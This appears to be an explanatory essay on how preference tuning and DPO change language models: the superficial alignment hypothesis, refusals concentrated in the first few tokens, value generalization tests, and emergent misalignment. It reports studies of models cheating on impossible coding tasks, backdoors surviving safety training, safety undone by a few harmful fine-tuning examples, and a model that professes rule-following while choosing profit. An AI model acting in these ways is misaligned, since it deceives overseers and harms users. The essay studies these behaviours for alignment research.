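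### A hypothesis from 1,000 examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, the paper's word for the tuning that follows, teaches it which style or format to use with people. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses, mostly from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles. Human judges compared its responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models, and rated them as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, then the leading model, and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback. Adding 30 conversations to the training set greatly improved the model's dialogue.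 Adding more examples helped little unless the prompts also became more varied.

The model was less reliable at refusing. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

The 1,000 examples were demonstrations, each showing a complete good response, so a developer can't use that figure to estimate how many comparisons they need. The examples contain about 750,000 tokens in total. Even at one bit per token, that is as much information as 2.7 million comparisons can supply when judges are right 80% of the time. Most of that information is about subjects such as physics and cooking and has little to do with style, but a demonstration still gives the developer far more useful information than a comparison.

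### Choosing among 66 tendencies

Suppose a pretrained model already has 66 distinct tendencies, and each is equally likely to be the one judges want. Picking one takes log₂ 66, or about 6.04 bits. A judge who is right 80% of the time supplies at most 1 − H(0.2) = 0.278 bits per comparison, so the developer needs at least

6.04 / 0.278 ≈ 22 comparisons

for practical certainty, or 20 for 95% confidence. A longer list makes little difference. With 1,000 tendencies, the floor for practical certainty is 36.

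This floor assumes that every comparison is as informative as possible. To see how many are enough, suppose the developer picks the tendency that predicts the most labels correctly. If each wrong tendency favors a different response from the right one on a random share f of the pairs, then after n comparisons

chance of picking a wrong tendency ≤ 65 × (1 − 0.2f)^n

| Share of pairs that separate a wrong tendency from the right one | Comparisons that suffice for 95% confidence |
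|---|---|
| 50% | 69 |
| 10% | 355 |
| 1% | 3,582 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

The last row is the case of honesty and hedging, where both explanations predict the same choice on every pair.

Building a new tendency has no such small bound, because there is no short list to choose from. If describing the new behavior takes a kilobyte of information that the model lacks, at least 29,000 labels would be needed if each provides 0.278 bits. A megabyte would take 29 million. The responses can supply some of this information if people or a stronger model write them. When the model being tuned writes both responses, the information has to come from the labels and the choice of prompts.

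Real training adjusts millions or billions of weights rather than going down a list and counting votes, and it may need many more comparisons than this arithmetic suggests. Gao and colleagues' reward models, for example, did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Once training starts to have an effect, though, behavior can change abruptly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) studies steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, and describes its effect as adding a constant to the log odds of a concept. If a tendency appears in 1% of responses, adding 2 to its log odds raises that to only 7%, but adding 5 raises it to 60%, and adding 8 raises it to 97%. If tuning works similarly, a developer could see almost no effect for a while and then a rapid change, without the model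 learning anything new in between.

### Measuring superficiality by program length

The original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "style", or say how little tuning counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length:

complexity of a task at level δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

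The program includes any training examples, extra weights or prompt that it needs. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it.

No one can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones. Some contained a prompt, some contained compressed examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others stored a small set of extra weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy on grade-school math problems to 72.2%. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4.

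Further improvement can require far more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on the math problems with about 275 times as many bits, and even the largest programs did not do much better. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, kept improving on the same problems until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes.

The main empirical objection to the hypothesis is that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more tuning data. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) raised it, taking the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance. In *WorldPM*, some reward models likewise kept improving on objective tests up to 15 million comparisons. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the definition must include the target level of performance, since doing a task as well as possible can take a much longer program than doing it well. This removes the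 contradiction but weakens the hypothesis, and they decline to name a program length or score that would count as superficial.

They also compared models before and after the developers' own tuning. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math score, while programs longer than 10,000 bits barely helped the tuned version. Tuning had therefore made an already reachable ability much easier to reach. Part of the difference may simply be because the developers' tuning data included the training set for these math problems.

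A program's length doesn't convert directly into a number of comparisons. Singling out one program of 4,358 bits, using labels that each provide 0.278 bits, would take at least 15,700 comparisons. Fewer might be enough if many programs work equally well. But the length doesn't include the data and trial runs used to find the program.

### What a new last layer can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest. A language model's last layer turns its internal summary of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze all the other layers of the pretrained Llama-2 and trained an adjustment to the last layer to match the predictions of Llama-2-Chat, the tuned version, as closely as possible. The adjustment can change which words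 the model picks, but not how the earlier layers process the text.

The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter model. Urial is a prompt containing a few examples in the desired style, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Math problems solved | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
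| With the Urial prompt | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
| Tuned on the *LIMA* examples | 5.8% | 84% | 42% |
| With a new last layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |

Across this model and a larger one, the new last layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of that in truthfulness and 58% of that in math. The *LIMA* examples made harmful answers more common. This fits the selection argument, since nearly all of those examples show a helpful answer and very few show a refusal.

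In one math problem, a customer buys three dozen donuts, two dozen cupcakes and six dozen cheesecakes, each at a different price per dozen. The pretrained model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it began "To find the total cost", worked through the items in order and multiplied each one correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. Llama-2-Chat didn't make this mistake. The more orderly style didn't fix the addition, but it did improve the reasoning, so style and ability aren't entirely separate.

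Chen and colleagues also extracted a version of the style adjustment from the 7B model and applied it to the 13B model, whose rate of harmful answers then fell from 80% to zero.

One weakness of their measure of superficiality is that a change confined to Llama-2-7B's last layer can still be large, because that layer contains about 131 million numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the last layer produced neither short programs nor high accuracy, and they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what one layer can express. The results also reflect everything that went into Llama-2-Chat, including demonstrations, so they don't isolate the effect of comparisons.

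### Why tuning concentrates on the opening

The new last layer matched Llama-2-Chat almost perfectly over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the pretrained and tuned models differed most. Many of the changed words were stylistic, such as "To" at the start of a solution or "Therefore" before the result. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that tuning on demonstrations mostly shifts stylistic tokens.

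A few such tokens can steer a whole response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave pretrained models 330 harmful requests and supplied the opening words of the reply. The table shows how often the models went on to give a harmful answer.

| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Gemma-7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
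| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the longest refusal opening, both pretrained models were about as safe as the tuned ones. They had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so tuning only had to supply the beginning. The tuned Llama-2 model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

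Qi and colleagues then took harmful answers to the same requests and measured the KL divergence between the tuned and pretrained models at each token. Most of the divergence was in the first few tokens, and the tuned models' predictions further into a harmful answer had hardly changed.

One explanation for why safety training changes the first few tokens of a response more than later ones is the training data. People who write demonstrations don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no feedback on what should follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument that also covers DPO. If the pretrained model already continues an opening consistently, the later tokens contribute little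 to the gradient, so training changes them little. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the way all these methods add up losses over a sequence, which gives early tokens a stronger training signal than later ones.

Whatever the cause, developers can change the pattern. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that start badly and then turn into a refusal, its difference from the pretrained model extended to later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with training in stages. A reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even ordinary training had some effect well past the opening.

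Two more recent methods also shift where training changes the model's output. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports high KL divergence throughout responses to safety prompts but low divergence on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation before deciding how to respond, and most of the divergence occurs in that assessment.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) tracks the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step. Tuning lowers it sharply at the start of a response. Even without tuning, it falls in pretrained models as a response grows longer, because each word the model writes limits what can sensibly come next. A small change at the start can therefore have a large effect on the rest of the response.

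### What DPO changes inside a model

Evidence from internal activations also suggests that training makes small changes to existing mechanisms. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less toxic. They prepared 24,576 pairs, but training stopped improving after about 6,000. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21, yet every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values, where 1 means no change in direction. The components that promote toxic words remained, but many small changes elsewhere shifted the model's activations so that they triggered these components less.

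This account turned out to be incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on four models and tested how much of the effect came from the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity. In the pretrained model, they set only those neurons to their activations after DPO. They then did the same with four much larger groups of neurons.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
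|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four large groups changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Full DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from slight shifts across the whole network, many of which partly cancel out. Yang and colleagues also matched or beat DPO on all four models without comparisons, by shifting activations away from a toxic direction they found with a classifier, though text quality dropped slightly. So the pretrained models already represented the difference between toxic and harmless text, and the comparisons in DPO mainly had to indicate which side to favor.

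Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, go further and argue that DPO amounts to adding almost the same vector to the model's internal state on every prompt. For a choice between two next tokens,

log-probability gap = h · (e_winner − e_loser)

where h is the model's final internal state and each e is the vector that the last layer uses for that token. DPO widens the gap by pushing h along the difference between the two vectors. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the shifts on different prompts were nearly parallel, and subtracting their average brought the model's behavior close to what it had been before DPO. The researchers conclude that DPO teaches models how to behave and not what to believe.

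The formula alone doesn't support such a general conclusion. As *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, it applies to a single choice between two tokens, and different pairs of tokens give different directions. The evidence for one shared direction therefore comes from the measurements, which come from one family of models. A shift in one direction also doesn't have to be superficial, because a general tendency toward honesty could lie along a single direction too.

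Researchers also disagree about where in the model the change happens. Raina and colleagues place it in the last layers. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied activations from a tuned one-billion-parameter model into its pretrained version, one layer at a time, and found most of the effect in a middle layer. That result comes from one pair of models and 80 comparisons, so it is weak evidence for any particular layer.

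Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, measured the effect of individual model components by switching them off one at a time. On the same prompt, some components pushed toward the preferred response and others pushed against it. In some cases, changing a single component reversed the outcome. DPO rearranged these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but didn't always remove them. The researchers also froze the model and trained small controllers that adjust its activations at a few points. These controllers had between 256 and 16,384 trainable parameters and performed about as well as DPO on three tasks, although the two methods used different training data.

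If a few hundred numbers are enough to represent a preference, the effective dimension of the learning problem may be far below 4,000. With 256 dimensions, the formula gives about 26,000 comparisons for a shortfall of 0.1, instead of 400,000, again with C set to 1 and γ left out. This is only a rough guide, since the theorem doesn't cover controllers of this kind.

### A quick change can still run deep

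Under the selection argument, a behavior learned from few examples need not be shallow. Choosing one of the 66 tendencies takes about six bits whether they are opening phrases or whole characters, such as a careful expert who checks sources and admits mistakes. Whether the chosen tendency carries over to unfamiliar situations and survives later training is a separate question.

A concentration of KL divergence in the opening doesn't show that only the opening changed, either. Suppose the pretrained model answers as the careful expert in one response out of 66, and the first sentence always shows which character is speaking. A policy that always chooses the expert has a KL divergence of ln 66, or about 4.2, from the starting model. A response's total divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token, and here all of it falls in the first sentence. After that, the two models make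 identical predictions given the same text, even though the policy has changed everything users read.

Qi and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence of a shallow change because they measured the divergence on harmful answers that the tuned model would rarely have begun itself. If the model had a deep tendency to avoid harm, it should have turned away from these answers partway through, and it mostly didn't. Its internal states may still contain information that its output doesn't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn at various points in harmful responses and examined the model's activations there. These activations separated harmful text from harmless text more clearly at later points in the response. The model could evidently represent the harm, but that information had too little influence on the next word.

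Narrow training can also affect more general representations. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer a single word, and then examined an internal direction that reflects whether a model is on the right track. In 44 of the 50 models, the trained word ranked as the most valuable option along this direction more often than before training, and the average increase was 15.2 percentage points. However, shifting the option's activations along the direction didn't make the model choose it more often, so the change may accompany the new preference without causing it.

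## Testing whether the change is a learned value

A learned value has to carry over to new situations, persist when it conflicts with other goals, and survive further training. A developer can test for each of these. The table shows the tests for a model tuned to admit its errors.

| Test | What the developer does | Result that suggests a learned value | Result that suggests a surface shift |
|---|---|---|---|
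| Carry-over | Tries situations unlike the training prompts, such as a coding task in which the model finds its own mistake | The model admits errors more often than before tuning | Only the wording changes, or the model admits errors only after complaints |
| Conflict | Makes honesty costly, for example by letting the model finish a task only if it hides a mistake | The model still admits errors more often than before, even as the cost rises | The model endorses honesty when asked but hides the mistake |
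| Survival | Trains the model further on other data, then repeats the first two tests | Most of the change remains | A small amount of further training removes it |

A learned value doesn't have to outweigh every competing consideration, since a person who values honesty may still keep a secret. The second test checks only whether tuning changed the model's choices and how large the downside of the new choices can get before they change back.

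### Training 49 values one at a time

Most of the evidence on these tests comes from models tuned on demonstrations. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, used comparisons, and their experiment combines the first two tests:

1. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The values range from giving honest feedback on creative work to leaving padding out of answers.
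2. They taught four pretrained Olmo and Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The examples for this step had nothing to do with any of the 66 values.
3. A language model went through 334,610 comparisons from six public datasets and judged which response better followed each value. For 49 of the values, the researchers could assemble 4,000 pairs with a clear difference, without using any pair twice.
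4. They used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each value's 4,000 pairs.
5. They tested every copy on 11,188 scenarios, each of which sets two of the 66 values against each other.

In one scenario, a gardener has no time to do research and demands a plain yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost. The model can give a confident answer or explain that it depends on local conditions. A judge model scores how far the response favors each value, and the average over all of a value's scenarios gives an alignment score between 0 and 1. If a is the score before tuning and a′ the score after it,

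generalization score = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if alignment rose, or (a′ − a) / a if it fell

Suppose a model starts at 0.60 on both honest feedback and respect for a user's choices. After training on honest feedback, it scores 0.70 on honest feedback. Its generalization score there is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap to 1.00. If respect for the user's choices drops to 0.45, the generalization score for respect is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25, because the model lost a quarter of the alignment it had.

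Tuning moved the models toward the target but left well over half of the gap. Liu and colleagues trained the four models on comparisons and, separately, on written examples. Across all eight combinations of model and method, the average score for the target value was between 0.26 and 0.42. The scenarios were new and always involved a conflict, so a change in opening phrases alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

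Training the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO also shifted values other than the target. Alignment with the target rose by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale, while alignment with the other values moved up or down by an average of 10 points. In the worst case, training on one value lowered alignment with another by 70 points. Direct competition explains little of this, because any given value is paired with the trained one in only five or six of its roughly 340 scenarios. Even losing all of them would lower its score by less than two points.

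The researchers compared each tuned model with its starting point, not with a model tuned on 4,000 random pairs, so some of the side effects may be common to all preference tuning. The same model, Qwen-3.6-27B, labeled the training pairs, wrote the scenarios and judged the responses. If it mislabels hedging as honesty, the error would affect both training and testing, and the honesty score would rise even if the tuned model had only learned to hedge.

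### Predicting the side effects

A developer would like to know in advance which other values will shift. The similarity of the values' descriptions barely predicted this. When Liu and colleagues compared that similarity with the measured shifts, the rank correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

Internal activations gave a much better prediction. For each value, the researchers had the model write responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds, which they called a persona vector. The more closely two values' persona vectors pointed in the same direction, the more training on one tended to raise the other. The correlation was 0.45, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. No measure of similarity could have exceeded a correlation of about 0.89,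 because it gives each pair of values a single score, while the size of the shift depends on which of the two is trained.

The side effects could come from the model, if it represents certain values in related ways, or from the data, if pairs that differ in one value usually differ in another. The evidence supports some role for the model. Persona vectors computed from the actual DPO pairs predicted the shifts only slightly better than vectors computed from generic examples, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If correlations in the data were the main cause, vectors from the actual pairs should have predicted the shifts clearly better.

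The pattern of shifts was also very similar across the four DPO models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four learned from the same pairs. The correlations were 0.58 to 0.69 between DPO models and models trained on written examples, which learned from different data.

Liu and colleagues also tested how firmly models hold to their training. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, using 12,000 comparisons for each set. They then placed each model in a conversation where it appeared to have already given an answer that violated its values, and the user's next message was a generic request to hear more. Models whose six values had similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. Whether the values had similar descriptions made no significant difference. Since every model was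 trained on the same number of comparisons, that number can't explain why some returned to their values and others didn't.

### Comparisons that differ in style but not in values

Ordinary preference datasets may contain little information about values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through both supervised and preference tuning. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

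Stances changed mostly during supervised tuning. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, instead raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions.

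Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed stances much less. On the three topics with detailed figures, DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points. The researchers describe the effect of preference tuning in general as minimal, although SimPO, a method related to DPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or writing style.

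To find out whether the data or the training method was responsible, Bhatia and colleagues wrote 9,453 new pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. With labels that favored support, DPO shifted the Llama model's stance on immigration by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. SimPO shifted it by 0.15, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty didn't shift it. When the labels favored opposition, which the model rarely expressed beforehand, DPO moved the model's stance only part of the way toward opposition.

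A dataset with many comparisons can therefore contain little evidence about a value. Liu and colleagues drew on six datasets, including the two that had changed stances so little, but kept only pairs with a clear difference in the value they wanted. Just 4,000 of those pairs were enough to produce a measurable shift. The two studies measure values differently, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the selection helped. Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs covered the same topics as their test questions, so the large shift they produced isn't evidence that the change carries over to other topics.

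### Carry-over from one subject to another

A stricter test of carry-over is to train on one subject and test on another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles, advice on engineering and on cooking, and harmful requests about cybercrime and about violence. Preferences carried over better with some training methods than with others. Generating new preference pairs for the second subject with a larger model helped most, but it made the tuned model's answers less varied.

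Their results also show why the test needs a baseline. Before tuning, a judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to human ones for 45% of the Reddit posts but only 16% of the news articles. A similar gap after tuning would be weak evidence on whether the preference had carried over, because the model already did worse on news articles.

In some experiments, training on comparisons alone carried over only slightly to other prompts. For *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models on 15 values, then counted how often each value appeared in responses to prompts about 212 political issues. In Mistral-Instruct, which had already had preference tuning or similar training, DPO raised the average from 2.8% to 4.5%. Telling the model to express the value, without the DPO training, raised it to 42.9%, and combining the two raised it to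 48.8%. The low figure for DPO doesn't prove that the training failed, because values such as humor and privacy are out of place in many political essays.

The clearest example of carry-over comes from a different kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations about health. A grader scored the responses for traits such as truthfulness and caution. A control model had the same amount of reinforcement learning, all of it ordinary.

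The health conversations improved scores on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can only pass by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. One evaluation got significantly worse. A habit specific to medical advice couldn't produce these results, so the model must have learned something more general. But detailed grading criteria give much more information than a choice between two responses, so the results don't show how many comparisons would have the same effect.

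### When acting on a value has a cost

A model can describe a value accurately and still not act on it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) taught a 110-billion-parameter model about a fictional shipping charter by training it on 190 million tokens of documents. It then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship for a voyage. In every example, the ship that the charter required was also the most profitable, so the examples were equally consistent with following the charter and with seeking profit.

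When the two motives pointed to different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with examples of choosing profit over the charter and repeated the fine-tuning. The new model followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation, the two models knew the charter equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit, so a developer who tested only what they said would have missed the difference.

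The researchers also varied the price of the ship that the charter required. As the price rose, the model trained on ambiguous examples kept following the charter, while the one trained with the 164 conflicting examples followed it less and less. Such a steep decline suggests a weak preference that a single test at a low price might not reveal.

These were demonstrations, but the same problem arises with comparisons when two features always occur together, as honesty and hedging did in the theater example. A few examples that separate the two motives can outweigh thousands that fit both. What the model had learned before fine-tuning determined its motive only when the new data were consistent with both.

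Another experiment with the charter tested whether learning some of its rules carried over to the rest. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. The model learned those five perfectly, whether or not it had read about the charter. It followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it hadn't. So even after reading about the rules, the model didn't acquire a general disposition to follow the charter.

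Pressure from the user is another kind of conflict. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave models a personality, such as sarcastic or loving, and then told them to stop playing a role. Models given only a written instruction to adopt the personality often went back to acting like a generic assistant. Fine-tuned models kept the personality more reliably, so the training had changed their default behavior.

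### Undoing the change with later training

The strongest evidence that the change is superficial comes from testing whether it survives further fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Someone can therefore remove a behavior with far fewer examples than the thousands a developer may need to train it.

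*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) measured how the amount of training data affects how well a trained behavior survives opposing training. The researchers trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples behaved better at first, but declined faster when the opposing training began and ended up worse. The decline then leveled off as the models neared their pretrained behavior. Larger models and models with more pretraining declined faster.

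The paper explains this by comparing the sizes of the datasets. Suppose a model has learned from a pretraining dataset k times as large as its safety dataset, and then trains on a small amount of new data. Under simplifying assumptions about how the data is distributed, the researchers prove that

loss of fit to the safety data ≈ constant × k × loss of fit to the pretraining data

If k is 1,000, the new data disturbs the safety training roughly a thousand times as much. On its own, this formula suggests that a larger safety dataset should hold up better, because it makes k smaller. In the experiments, larger safety datasets held up worse. The paper attributes this to a force like that of a stretched spring, which returns a model to its pretrained behavior faster when training has moved it further away.

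Easy reversal doesn't prove that the original change was shallow, though. If tuning selects one of the tendencies a model already has, even one as broad as a whole character, then selecting a different one should be just as easy. Quick reversal shows that the old behavior is still available. Training directly against a value is therefore a harsh test, and it is more informative to check whether the value survives training on something unrelated.

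Surviving further training doesn't prove that a change is a learned value either. *Beyond Safe Data* also cites work on backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Backdoors have survived supervised tuning, RLHF and training designed to remove bad behavior, but they fail the carry-over test.

Some changes last longer than others. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers built values into models during pretraining and then disabled the mechanism behind refusals. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, but those given values from the start of pretraining kept their lead on tests of values. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model for good behavior in many subjects. When they later trained both that model and a control to give bad medical advice, the model lost less of its good behavior than the control did. They say they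 don't yet know which part of the training made the difference.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Training on a narrow task can also change behavior far outside it, sometimes unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful responses to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen model. It didn't appear when the code was secure or when the insecure code came with an educational purpose.

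The educational version also contained flawed code but didn't produce the change, so the flaws themselves can't have caused it. The models seem to have learned from what the code implied about its author's character, and a careless or malicious author behaves badly in other ways too.

Later studies found the same effect with other training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers produced it with bad advice on various subjects, while good advice on the same subjects did no harm. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adding an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to 21–24%. The tuned model could evidently still use the original representation of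 honesty, which is consistent with training having selected among tendencies the model already had.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a possible reason for the breadth. Models trained on different narrow datasets moved in nearly the same internal direction, and one group of researchers argues that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions drew much worse answers than others, and that activations from before the narrow training helped predict which. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a model's existing representations help predict the side effects of DPO.

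The broad effect can also be easy to suppress. The OpenAI researchers removed it completely from a model trained on insecure code with only 200 harmless examples, as far as their tests could show. But *Knowingly Wrong* cites a 2026 experiment in which, after later harmless training, the misbehavior no longer appeared in general tests but persisted on prompts that resembled the original training data. A survival test should therefore include such prompts. Otherwise, a developer may conclude that a behavior has disappeared when it still occurs under certain conditions.

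These experiments used demonstrations or graded rewards. Arora and colleagues used comparisons and found milder side effects. The models became more validating and expressed more empathy after training on any of the 15 values. Training on creativity made them more willing to fulfill harmful requests than training on deception or violence did. Part of this may come from the instruction to express the value, which the researchers left in the prompt for these tests.

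### No measured curve for carry-over

Literature searches found no experiment that varies the number of comparisons for one value and measures how far the value generalizes. Liu and colleagues always used 4,000 pairs to train a single value. Perhaps 400 pairs would have produced the same shifts, or 40,000 would have produced larger ones with fewer side effects.

Several experiments come close. Arora and colleagues used datasets of 637 to 66,509 pairs, and values with more pairs tended to appear more often in the responses, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. But each dataset was for a different value, and some values are easier to express than others. Justice, with 3,590 pairs, appeared in 50% of responses, while curiosity, with 15,758, appeared in 14%. *Olmo 3* reports experiments that varied the number of comparisons, but they measured performance on benchmarks.

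*Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared DPO with supervised tuning over the course of training, in a model that handles images and text. DPO was slower to learn the answer format in the training data, but did better when a task required an unfamiliar format, and its advantage grew with more training. This suggests that generalization can develop later than performance on familiar prompts. However, the paper tested an answer format rather than a value, and tracked training steps rather than the number of distinct comparisons.

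There is also evidence that longer training can cause unwanted changes beyond the target behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned on unrelated questions, while models stopped after eight steps had learned the coding task and remained aligned. If comparisons work the same way, a developer who adds data until the target behavior is perfect may also cause side effects.

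### Surface shift, learned value or something in between

The surface reading fits ordinary preference datasets well, because most of their pairs differ in style and so models learn style from them. It explains Liu and colleagues' results less well, because a change in wording wouldn't alter how models resolve thousands of new conflicts, or shift other values in a pattern that the models' activations partly predict.

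Those results don't establish that the models learned the intended values, either. The models only partly passed a combined test of carry-over and conflict, and the researchers didn't test whether the shifts survive further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues found improvements in both carry-over and survival, which shows that tuning can produce something close to a learned value, but they used much richer feedback than comparisons provide.

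A third reading, which fits more of the evidence, is that tuning often produces a broad tendency that only partly overlaps with the intended value. A model trained to be empathetic may become generally agreeable, and one trained on flawed code may take on the character of someone who would write it. This would explain why side effects in the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model were more than half as large as the intended change. The case is still incomplete because no one has shown how much of that shift would also follow from tuning on random pairs.

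The developer needs different data depending on which reading is correct. If the change is superficial, the developer needs more varied prompts. If the model has learned a broad tendency close to the intended one, more comparisons of the same kind will strengthen the side effects along with the target, so the developer needs pairs in which the learned and intended tendencies lead to different choices.

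## Setting and checking a budget for one behavior

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to admit that it doesn't know an answer instead of guessing. The developer can estimate how many comparisons this takes by running a small pilot, collecting labels in rounds and testing the model after each round, since no formula gives a reliable number. The project's numbers are invented, but those from named studies are real.

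### A pilot of 200 pairs

The developer first needs questions that the model can answer and questions that it can't. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, sampled 20 responses to each question and counted how many were correct. The developer can use this method to find 100 questions that the model nearly always gets right and 100 that it nearly always gets wrong. Two people then judge each question, choosing between a response that answers it and one that admits ignorance, which makes 400 judgments.

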